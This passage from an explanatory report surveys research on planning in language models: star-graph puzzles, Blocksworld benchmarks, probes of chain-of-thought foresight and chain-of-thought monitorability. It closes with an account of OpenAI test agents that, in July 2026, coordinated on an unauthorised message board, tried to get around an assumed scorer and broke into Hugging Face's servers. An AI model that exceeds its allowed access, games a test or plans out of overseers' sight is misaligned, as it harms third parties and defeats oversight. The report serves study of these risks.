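Their experiments fit this account. The researchers trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a recurrent network called Mamba on 200,000 puzzles, until the models made no mistakes on the training data. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as guessing would. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that branch to its tip, whether or not the target was there, which suggests they had learned to copy a branch from the puzzle but not to choose the right one.

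Two changes to the training support the explanation. When the models wrote the path in reverse, from the target to the start, even those trained from scratch solved the puzzles, because every step was then a simple lookup. Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training made copying impossible. Most of the puzzles then became too hard to learn, but the models succeeded on some easier ones, where they learned the points nearest the target first.

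Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but didn't test, that the same problem affects tasks such as writing stories, where an author may need to decide on a late event before writing an early one. The rhyming experiments are evidence against a broad version of the claim, since in some models trained with teacher forcing, a later rhyme does influence earlier words. A star graph is an extreme case because its later tokens provide no information about how to choose the first one, while a line of verse offers many partial clues.

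### Whether the task or the training is to blame

Despite this failure, transformers can in theory represent a solution to the puzzle, as Frydenlund (2024) proved in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*. In some settings, a transformer in which every token can receive information from every other token also learned to solve the puzzle consistently.

Language models have the further restriction that each token can draw only on earlier ones. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small transformers with this restriction and confirmed that they fail on the standard task, even with only two branches of four points each. Several small changes to the training made the task learnable, at least on small graphs.

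In one version, the target could be any point on the branch, not just the tip. In another, the training set mixed branches of different lengths. In a third, the network was trained on forked branches and tested on ordinary stars. Frydenlund also hid or replaced some of the correct earlier tokens during training, and tried a different loss that made the network rank all remaining points on the path instead of predicting only the next one.

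Frydenlund argues that these changes all work by giving the network easier versions of the same trace, which it can learn first and then extend. For example, a target two steps from the start takes a shorter trace than one at the tip, and a network that has learned the short trace only needs to repeat the same lookup to go further. Some of these versions still allow copying, so copying can't be the only obstacle. The standard task is hard to learn because it has no intermediate problems between copying one connection and tracing a whole branch.

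Frydenlund had networks begin by listing the first point of every branch together with its tip, in numerical order. Only four of 80 runs learned the task. The networks learned to tell first points from tips and could sort one of the two groups, but they usually couldn't match each first point with its tip. Listing the pairs doesn't involve choosing a branch, so Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is tracing a branch, not planning.

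A model that works backwards from the target never has to compare outcomes, because only one path leads back. The puzzle measures how many dependent lookups a model can carry out without writing anything down. A planner needs this ability to follow the consequences of an action, but a model could have it and still be poor at comparing plans.

None of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the graphs grew. Minor details of the original experiments also made learning harder than necessary. Bachmann and Nagarajan, for instance, reused a fixed set of puzzles and put the question after the graph. Under similar settings, letting the target be any point on the branch succeeded in only three of 20 runs. Frydenlund therefore advises against using the task to judge how well new methods plan.

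### Learning from easy and hard puzzles together

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2024) got transformers to search far deeper by changing the training puzzles. They used more varied graphs, with one-way connections and no loops, and asked the model for the next point on a path from a start to a goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model has to search before it can tell the right path from the wrong ones.

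Most randomly generated graphs need only one or two steps of lookahead, and puzzles become exponentially rarer as depth increases. A network trained on such graphs did badly even on puzzles five steps deep, although it had seen some in training. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a set with equal numbers of puzzles at every depth, designed so that simple rules of thumb wouldn't work.

They trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million of these puzzles, with up to 41 points and lookaheads of up to 20. It became nearly perfect at every lookahead in its training range. The results were similar in an experiment with the connections written as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

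A six-layer network can't look 20 steps ahead by taking one step per layer. Saparov and colleagues propose that it merges paths. Suppose A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. One layer can record at each point what comes next, so A's vector contains B and C's contains D. In the next layer, each point adds what its neighbour has recorded, so A's vector now contains B and C, and C's contains D and E. In the layer after that, A's vector takes in everything recorded at C, and so reaches E. In this idealised version,

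reach after n layers = 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps

which gives 32 steps after six layers.

To test this explanation, they changed individual attention weights and parts of the input, and reconstructed which operations had affected the answer. They found path merging in almost all the puzzles they examined in the trained networks, but not in a network with random parameters. The trained networks often merged smaller sets of points than they could have, because their training never required the full range.

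Path merging lets a transformer follow a long chain of lookups in few sequential steps, if it can compute pieces of the chain in parallel and join them. This is an exception to the view that transformers are poorly suited to following one candidate plan far into the future. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' argument about the limits of a single forward pass concerned planning under uncertainty, which they expect to be much harder to split up this way.

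When Saparov and colleagues trained the network on lookaheads of up to 12, it could also solve puzzles with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none deeper. With the number of layers fixed, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger networks needed about as many examples as smaller ones to find the solution.

Letting the network write out its search didn't fully solve this problem. Saparov and colleagues trained networks to continue a depth-first search, which follows one path until it ends and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough for graphs of any size, but learning still became harder as graphs grew. Their main networks let every token receive information from every other, which makes the task easier than it is for language models. Networks closer to language models had the same difficulties with size.

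Frydenlund's explanation accounts for most of the difference between these results and Bachmann and Nagarajan's. The balanced set contains many shallow puzzles, so a network can learn to do one or two lookups before it has to learn to do 20. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each network on graphs of a single size, with every target at the same distance.

### Routes stored in the weights

In all these experiments, the graph is in the prompt and changes every time. A language model often has to plan instead with facts it learned in training. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied this case by training transformers on many paths through one fixed graph. Each training example gave a start, a target and a path between them, and the model never saw a map of the whole graph.

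They proved that a one-layer transformer is enough, in principle, to find a valid path between any two connected points, because it can store two tables in its weights. One table records which points are next to each other, and the other records which points lead to which targets. The score for moving to point k is then

score(k) = M(current point, k) + V(target, k)

where M is high if a connection leads from the current point to k, and V is high if k is on the way to the target. Someone with complete tables can follow the scores from point to point without ever searching. This is amortised planning in a very simple form.

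Wang and colleagues then used a simplified transformer to work out what training puts in these tables. One table records the connections that appear in the training data. The other records that k leads to a target only if some training path to that target passed through k. Training doesn't add further entries by combining paths.

Suppose the training data contains a path from A through B to C, another from C through D to E, and a third from A to F. To get from A to E, a person would join the first two paths at C. The model's first table allows a move from A to either B or F. Its second table has no entry linking B with E, because no training path to E passed through B, so B scores no higher than F.

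As this analysis predicts, the transformers in their experiments were highly accurate overall, but much less accurate when the start and target were connected only through pieces of separate training paths. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Blocksworld, a standard planning test about stacking blocks. The missing entries also support mattmacdermott's doubt that a network can use everything it has learned wherever it would help, since the model here has learned every connection on the route and still can't find the route.

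This limit comes from what the training paths contain, and it applies to answers given without written steps. Training on the joined path would add the missing entries. A model could also write "A to C, then C to E" and solve the two halves separately, since it has learned both.

### How deep a plan training can discover

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, returned to star graphs to test how many steps of planning a model can discover without training on easier puzzles. They trained each model on branches of a single length and asked only for the first step, so the model had no path to copy. They also tested much larger models than earlier studies had.

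They measure depth by the number of points in each branch, so the example at the start of this section has a depth of three. They left out depth two, where the answer is simply the point next to the target. To compare puzzles with different numbers of branches k, they converted accuracy into a score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill of 0 means guessing, and 1 means perfect performance. A model counts as able to plan at a given depth if, for at least one number of branches (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10), it scores so well that a guessing model would do as well less than once in 100,000 tests.

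| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The models had to answer immediately, and Xu and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4 because OpenAI doesn't offer this to the public, so its true limit may be higher than seven.

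The small transformer's limit is consistent with the earlier failures. Frydenlund's shortest branches had four points after the start, one more than this network could handle. Making the network wider or deeper didn't help, even with 32 layers instead of eight. Because Xu and colleagues had removed the opportunity to copy, their result also shows that the task stays hard without the Clever Hans cheat.

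Larger models handled more branches much better, but could plan only slightly deeper. The small transformer failed at depth three when there were ten branches, while a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved those puzzles perfectly. At depth four, the Qwen model did no better than chance.

### Detectable planning and reliable planning

Passing at depth seven doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 can reliably plan seven steps. Xu and colleagues tested it on 100 puzzles per setting. With ten branches, a model needs only 26 right answers to pass, and guessing would get about ten. GPT-5.4's average skill with examples was 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six, and it failed at depth eight.

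The measure can also understate a model's ability. It gives GPT-5.4 a maximum depth of five without examples. At depth six, however, the model's skill was above zero for all five branch counts, averaging 0.19. None of the five results passed the strict test on its own, but a model that was only guessing would be very unlikely to produce all five.

The fine-tuned models present a different difficulty, because their scores were usually close to 1 or 0. At depth five, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches and at chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o solved depth five for every number of branches except four. A firm limit on depth should not depend so irregularly on the number of branches. Luck during training probably affects whether a model finds the solution, so running each experiment several times would give a better estimate of the limit.

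The training sets were also small. The small transformer was trained on 100,000 puzzles, the Qwen models on 10,000 or 2,000 depending on their size, and GPT-4o on only 100, while Saparov and colleagues used 883 million. Xu and colleagues accept that more data might raise the limit for the commercial models but doubt that data alone would remove it. Models' scores fell from near-perfect to the level of guessing when the depth increased by one, and more data did not overcome the limit in the open models.

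### What a model can do once it has found a method

Xu and colleagues explain the conflicting results by distinguishing what a transformer can represent from what it discovers in training. Saparov and colleagues' networks show that a transformer can represent a very deep trace. But transformers discover only shallow traces when every training puzzle has the same depth and only the final answer counts.

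Fine-tuned models could apply a method to deeper puzzles than those from which they could discover it. Models that had learned to solve puzzles at depth five also did better than chance at depths up to eight, although models trained directly on depths six to eight did no better than chance. (One passage in the paper implies that GPT-4o reached depth nine.) The models had therefore learned something more general than a fixed five-step procedure.

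When the models failed on deeper puzzles, they often gave a point on the correct branch that was too far from the start, as if they had traced back from the target and stopped too soon. For Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of mistakes were of this kind. Attention patterns in the small transformer also suggest that it works backwards. On solved puzzles with at least three branches, its attention concentrated on the correct branch, with earlier layers attending to the target and later ones to points closer to the start. Xu and colleagues didn't change these patterns to see whether the answer changed, so the attention evidence is only suggestive.

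In another experiment, Xu and colleagues removed most of the difficulty by training the models to write out each point while tracing back from the target. The fine-tuned language models learned this within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even at depth 20. The small transformer also solved most of these puzzles, though it failed at some combinations of depth and number of branches.

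The researchers then trained the small transformer further, removing the written steps one at a time so that it had to do more of the trace in its activations. On puzzles with two branches, it learned to reach depth six with no written steps, twice the depth it had discovered without help. With three or more branches, it still couldn't get beyond depth three. A developer can therefore train a model to move some planning from text into activations, but in this small network the gain was limited to puzzles with two branches.

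Whether a method works on problems longer than those in training may depend on the structure of the task. Sarrof, Du and colleagues, in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, studied this for the simpler task of checking a finished plan. Suppose a plan adds balls of various colours to a bag and removes them, and the model has to determine whether the bag contains red at the end. If the rules forbid adding a colour that is already there or removing one that isn't, the model can check a plan of any length by counting the additions and removals of red. If the rules allow such redundant actions, the model has to find the last action that affected red, and their theory predicts that a transformer trained on short plans will not learn to do this reliably for longer ones.

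### What the limits mean for ordinary training

Text on the internet contains plans of many lengths, so ordinary training resembles Saparov and colleagues' mixed puzzles more than a set with a single fixed depth. A language model might therefore discover deeper plans than the fine-tuning experiments suggest. But ordinary text isn't balanced as their puzzles were. Deep problems are probably rare, most offer shortcuts, and writers often spell out the intermediate steps. GPT-5.4 was trained on an enormous range of text and still couldn't get past depth seven.

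Star graphs may also be unusually hard for a language model because their labels mean nothing. Frydenlund suspects that meaningful labels would make tracing much easier. Someone who knows that a key opens a door doesn't have to look up the connection in a shuffled list. Xu and colleagues instead think the meaningless labels make star graphs a clean and simple test, since solving one requires only that the model repeat the same lookup. They think a failure there is a bad sign for harder tasks. Both views are reasonable, but neither shows how to convert a depth of seven into a number of steps in a real plan, where one step might be a subgoal that covers hours of work.

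Like the training in Xu and colleagues' main experiments, reinforcement learning often rewards only the final result. But reasoning models can usually write before they answer, and writing makes it much easier to learn to trace a path many steps deep. As long as that is true, rewarding models for solving long problems should mostly encourage longer written plans, which would help overseers who monitor written reasoning.

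In all these puzzles the researchers supply the target, so the results show how far ahead a model can plan when given a goal, but not whether it would acquire a goal on its own.

### Models that reason in activations over many passes

These limits apply to standard transformers that answer in a single forward pass. Several methods give a model more hidden computation. Xu and colleagues discuss Coconut, which trains a model to replace written reasoning with internal states, and CODI, which trains a model to match the internal states of another model that has reasoned in writing. They point out that both methods start from worked-out reasoning, so neither shows that a model would discover a deep plan on its own.

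Looped transformers, which reuse their layers, challenge the limits more directly. Tracing a branch means repeating one lookup, and a looped network would have to learn that lookup only once, as with the Sokoban network's routes. Saparov and colleagues suggest looping as one way to make search easier to learn.

These tests used the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses some looping and may not have the same limit. A useful test would give a looped model star graphs of increasing depth and vary the number of loops, with written reasoning turned off. If each extra loop let the model trace a fixed number of further steps, looping would be helping it carry out more steps of a method it already had. Training new looped models at a single depth would then show whether looping also makes the method easier to discover.

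## Plans written out in the chain of thought

GPT-5.4's limit of about seven steps on star graphs applies only when the model has to answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, and developers use reinforcement learning to make that text more useful. These models can now solve planning problems that no language model could solve a few years ago. Overseers can also read the plans in the chain of thought, although the text may not match the computation that produced the answer.

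### What writing adds to a forward pass

Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so it can do at most 64 layers of sequential computation before its first token. After 1,000 tokens, the maximum is 1,000 × 64 = 64,000 layers.

A transformer can send information from its top layer back to its bottom layer only through the tokens it generates, because attention does not carry information from higher layers to lower ones. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17 bits, while the vector it comes from contains thousands of numbers. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text many times, which is the main reason to hope that the text will reveal the plan.

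Blocksworld, a standard test in automated planning research, shows what a model can do by writing out a plan in its chain of thought. A hand moves blocks on a table, one at a time, and can't lift a block that has another on top. The problem below adds one requirement to an example from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). A blue block sits on an orange one, and a red and a yellow block stand separately on the table. The goal is a tower with red at the bottom, blue in the middle and orange on top.

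A model might first propose to lift the blue block off the orange one, put blue on the table, and stack orange on blue. If it writes down the result, it can compare that with the goal. Orange is on blue, as required, but blue is on the table instead of on red, and the hand can't lift blue while orange is on top of it. The mistake was putting blue on the table, so the revised plan is to lift blue off orange, stack it on red, then pick up orange and stack it on blue.

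Each check is shallow because it needs only the current arrangement and one rule. The arrangements depend on one another, but the model can look up one it has already written down instead of working it out again. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes the difficulty of larger Blocksworld problems to the need to keep a consistent record of the world over many steps and to recover from an action that has blocked further progress.

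### How rewards for answers encourage checking

Reasoning models usually learn by the ordinary reinforcement learning that Kobayashi and colleagues tried first, in which a program checks only the final answers. If two of eight attempts solve the block problem, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then makes each token in a successful attempt more likely, with a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each token in a failed attempt less likely, with a weight of about −0.6.

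This calculation doesn't reward planning directly, but if attempts succeed more often when the model proposes a plan, checks it and revises it, training will make those habits more common. A false or irrelevant sentence in a successful attempt also gets +1.7. Over many problems, sentences that make failure more likely should become rarer, but training doesn't discourage false sentences that have no such effect.

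Planning also has a cost. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained agents to maximise

expected total of γᵗ · (task reward − dₜ · cost of writing the plan)

where dₜ is 1 if the agent writes a new plan at step t and 0 if it keeps the old one, and γ makes later rewards count for less. In tests on an untrained 70-billion-parameter model, planning before every action worked worse than planning at intervals, and so did never planning. A smaller model, trained first on examples and then by reinforcement learning in a survival game called Crafter, learned to write a plan, follow it and replace it when necessary.

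### The case that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has been the best-known critic of claims that language models plan. A model trained on thousands of travel itineraries can produce a sensible one without predicting the consequences of any action, so success on everyday tasks is poor evidence of planning. Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench, which instead uses problems whose solutions a program can verify. The prompt gives the rules for every action, including what must be true before it and what changes after it.

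The main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them, and an earlier model, InstructGPT, solved 6.8%. When GPT-4 only had to work out the effects of a given series of actions, it was right 31.8% of the time, so it was failing to predict consequences as well as to choose among them.

The disguised version, called Mystery Blocksworld, makes the critics' strongest point. It keeps every rule and replaces the names. "Nothing is on top of the block" becomes "province", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", and the four actions get misleading names such as "attack" and "feast". With red, blue and orange renamed a, b and c, the solution to the problem above becomes:

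| Ordinary wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|
| Lift blue off orange | Feast object b from object c |
| Stack blue on red | Overcome object b from object a |
| Pick up orange | Attack object c |
| Stack orange on blue | Overcome object c from object b |

A conventional planning program doesn't use the meanings of the names, so the two problems are identical to it, but language models did much worse on the disguised version. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best model without a trained reasoning stage, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the disguised ones. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 fell from 34.3% to 4.3%. No model without a trained reasoning stage reached 5% on the disguised set.

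They also gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the disguised terms back into blocks, and it still scored only 10%. Even perfect translation would probably have raised it only to its ordinary score of about 34%. They concluded that these models were retrieving approximate matches from their training data. The result fits that explanation well, since a system that planned from the rules in the prompt should not have depended so heavily on the word "block".

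### What the disguise tests about abstraction

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes the disguised problems as a test of whether a model recovers the symbolic structure beneath the words. "Clear" in one version plays the same role as "province" in the other, because both determine which objects the hand can lift. A model with an abstract variable for that role could use it under either name.

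The test is less informative about other kinds of abstraction, since a model could handle the new names perfectly and still plan one action at a time, without subgoals. Failure is also ambiguous, because the new names make the rules harder to follow even for a model that could plan with them. Misleading words such as "attack" bring in associations that the model has to suppress, and random strings are long and easy to confuse.

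### Reasoning models from 2024 to 2026

Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When they replaced the misleading words with random strings and gave the rules in a more precise format, the model still solved 37.3%.

They called this a large improvement but not a robust one. On 110 ordinary problems with six to 20 blocks, which need at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. It recognised 27% of impossible problems as impossible, and for 54% of them it wrote a full plan that could not work. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all the standard problems in about a quarter of a second each and guarantees correct answers.

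Later models have surpassed most of these results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from a planning competition. The problems are much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. A random-names version of the problems replaced the names of all actions, objects and facts with random strings.

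| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner tested) | 234 | 234 |

These results refute the claim that language models can't produce valid plans for unfamiliar problems. They also show that wording matters less than it did, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems when the names were random, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer.

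Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain behind the random names, for example by noticing that the rules matched Sokoban. It consistently recognised four domains, including Blocksworld, and never recognised the other four. If recognition explained its success, the random names should have reduced the number of problems it solved by much more in the domains it didn't recognise. The number fell by seven in each group, from 104 in the recognised domains and from 141 in the others.

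The language models had an advantage in computing power over the conventional planners. Each planner had 30 minutes on a single processor core, while the models ran on large clusters of chips. The models did best in domains where the same series of actions solves most problems. In Spanner, one such domain, Gemini solved all 45 problems and the best planner solved 38. In Sokoban, where a bad push can make a level unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch, a well-known method that always works and needs almost no search. A valid plan of several hundred steps may therefore show that a model can reliably keep track of a problem's state more than that it can look ahead.

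Results on PlanBench's own disguised Blocksworld are less consistent. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; since updated with models from 2026) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved 97.0% of a sample without help and GPT-5.4 only 33.3%. GPT-5.4's settings may explain its low score, because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% over four PlanBench tests on which GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%. Another language model graded the answers, which is less reliable than using a validation program.

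Smaller open models still have a specific weakness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted a formula with two separate abilities better than a formula with one:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ converts a difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a model with a 90% chance on one ability and a 20% chance on the other has an 18% chance overall.

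The first ability is reasoning about single steps, such as whether an action is allowed and what it changes. It improved with model size and with written reasoning. The second is reasoning about the whole problem, such as whether the agent can ever reach a given situation, or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. In the block problem, "orange is clear" is one of those facts. This second ability hardly improved, even when the models kept files listing the states they had visited and the dead ends they had found. Written reasoning thus seems to have helped these models follow a plan more than it helped them work out what is possible. The study includes no model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the most capable models may not have this weakness.

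The prompt states the goal in all these tests, as it does in the path-finding puzzles, so high scores don't show that a model would acquire a goal of its own.

### What the sceptics now say

Kambhampati's group no longer bases its argument on low scores. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that models perform better when they write before answering. They credit much of the gain to the programs that check answers during training, because the results of those checks end up in the model's parameters. They object to treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thought.

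When DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", readers tend to assume that something has just become clear to it. Critics reply that the next forward pass differs from the previous one only in having one extra token in its input. They also argue that, in the cases researchers can check, the problem and the chain of thought together often don't lead logically to the answer.

In the group's main experiment, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Semantics*) trained transformers to write out an A-star search before giving the shortest path through a maze, as Lehnert and colleagues had done. The format is strict, so a program can check every line. The models often gave a correct path after an invalid search. The researchers then paired each maze in the training data with the search for a different maze. Models trained on this mismatched data solved about as many mazes as those trained on correct searches,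 and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning on answers made more paths correct without making the searches more valid.

This experiment shows that a transformer can write text that looks like a search without using that search to find its answer. This weakens the assumption that people can inspect a transformer's planning by reading its A-star output. The experiment is weaker evidence about large language models, because the maze models had half a billion parameters and were trained only on mazes, so their tokens never had the meanings that English words acquire from ordinary text.

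### How far ahead a reasoning model has planned

If a model settled its whole plan before it began to write, its chain of thought would only record that plan. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such plans in two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning on the test tasks to gauge how much planning is possible when a model knows a task well.

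Their probes read the activations at one token of the chain of thought, from its first few tokens to its last. In simplified form, each probe computes

prediction = softmax( f(h · A) · B · L )

where h is the vector of activations, A and B are small learned matrices, f is a fixed function, and L is the model's own matrix for converting vectors into word scores. Separate probes predicted the final answer, each of the next eight tokens, and the total length of the reasoning (for which a single number replaced the word scores). If the model had a precise plan at the start, all three should have been readable there.

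On problems that need many steps, the probe could not read the final answer until the written reasoning had worked it out. In the Parity task, the model must determine whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. In the specially trained model, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, no better than guessing, and 0.97 after the last. In the Cycle task, the model must determine whether two points on a graph are connected, and the answer became readable only when the written reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

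On general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probes could often detect a likely answer within the first few tokens, but these early answers were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues therefore interpret them as a rough impression, not the result of a plan. They used the same signal to skip reasoning when the model already seemed confident. For Qwen3-32B, this removed the chain of thought from 16.2% of common-sense questions and none of the Parity problems, with almost no loss of accuracy across all 12 tasks.

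The probes for upcoming tokens also detected little foresight. In the specially trained model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy declined after that. Accuracy stayed high for longer on Parity and Cycle, where the text follows a regular pattern that a probe can learn to continue.

Reasoning length was only an apparent exception. Probes at the start predicted the total length well on Parity and on Subsum, a task about finding the largest sum within a list of numbers. But in both tasks a longer list leads to longer reasoning, so the probes needed only to detect the input's length. Early predictions were poor on Cycle, where reasoning length depends on the distance between the two points and not on the size of the input.

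Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the models plan only a short way ahead. The evidence better supports a slightly different claim, that the models have not solved the problem in advance. Someone who intends to count the digits one by one has a complete plan but can't know the answer until the last digit. A model might have an abstract plan like this from the start without it appearing in any of the three predictions. A failed probe also shows only that this probe could not find the information. But the models scored close to chance on Parity and Cycle when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so on these tasks they did depend on what they wrote.

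### Reading written plans as a safeguard

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues argued that when a task is too long for a model to work out in its activations, the model has to use its written reasoning as working memory. A person or another model can read that text and may notice a harmful plan before the model acts on it. This would count against the premise that overseers cannot see the problem in time. Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile, because changes in training or model design could remove it.

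The limit on unseen planning supports the argument, and so does evidence that written plans can control an agent's behaviour, at least when a person supplies them. After reinforcement learning, Paglieri and colleagues' agents followed plans written by people and reached goals in Crafter that they could not reach on their own, including collecting diamonds. Training on examples alone did not produce this ability.

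Models can also contain relevant information that doesn't affect what they write. Huang and colleagues trained probes to judge from a model's activations whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, while the models' own stated judgements were right 50% of the time. On easy questions, where a likely answer is present almost from the start, the written reasoning may have little influence on the result.

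The maze experiment points to a gap in the argument. A model that needs its text as working memory must store information there, but that information doesn't have to match what the words mean to a reader. Pretraining on human writing makes a match likely, because the model has learned to use words as people do, but rewarding the model for correct answers does nothing to preserve that match.

The most direct evidence about a current model is OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased, which means that overseers can learn less about the model's behaviour by reading that reasoning. The text may still expose many harmful plans. But Astra can probably complete fairly long tasks without written reasoning, as the rough estimate described earlier suggests, so overseers can't assume that it needs to write down its plans for those tasks.

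A harmful plan in a model's written reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that no such plan exists. The commands an agent sends to other programs are more dependable evidence in one respect, since they have to mean something outside the model, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge. But when an agent acts on real systems, a command may reveal the plan only when the agent is already carrying it out.

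## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Hundreds of agents worked on the attack together, organising it on a message board they had set up without permission. The planners in the earlier cases could affect only a game board, a puzzle or a text, but these agents acted on other people's computers.

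Two reports published on 26 August 2026 give the fullest account of the break-in. OpenAI wrote one. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was written by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint in whichever transcript they were reading.

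### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent is given a known weakness in a piece of software and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Under the instructions, an agent that got the flag any other way would fail. OpenAI ran every agent in a separate sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and from other agents. It also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

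Many of the tasks had no solution. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22% of the total) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

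### From a request for help to an attack

All the agents could install software from a shared internal store. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same store and that it could leave messages there. It posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had.

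The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but most of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around it.

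On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, and about 700 agents took part altogether. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private data and code.

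Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all those METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Detection and response

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led investigators to ExploitGym agents that were breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure, and on 20 July OpenAI first connected the Hugging Face intrusion with its own agents. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, informed Hugging Face and made the incident public on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model.

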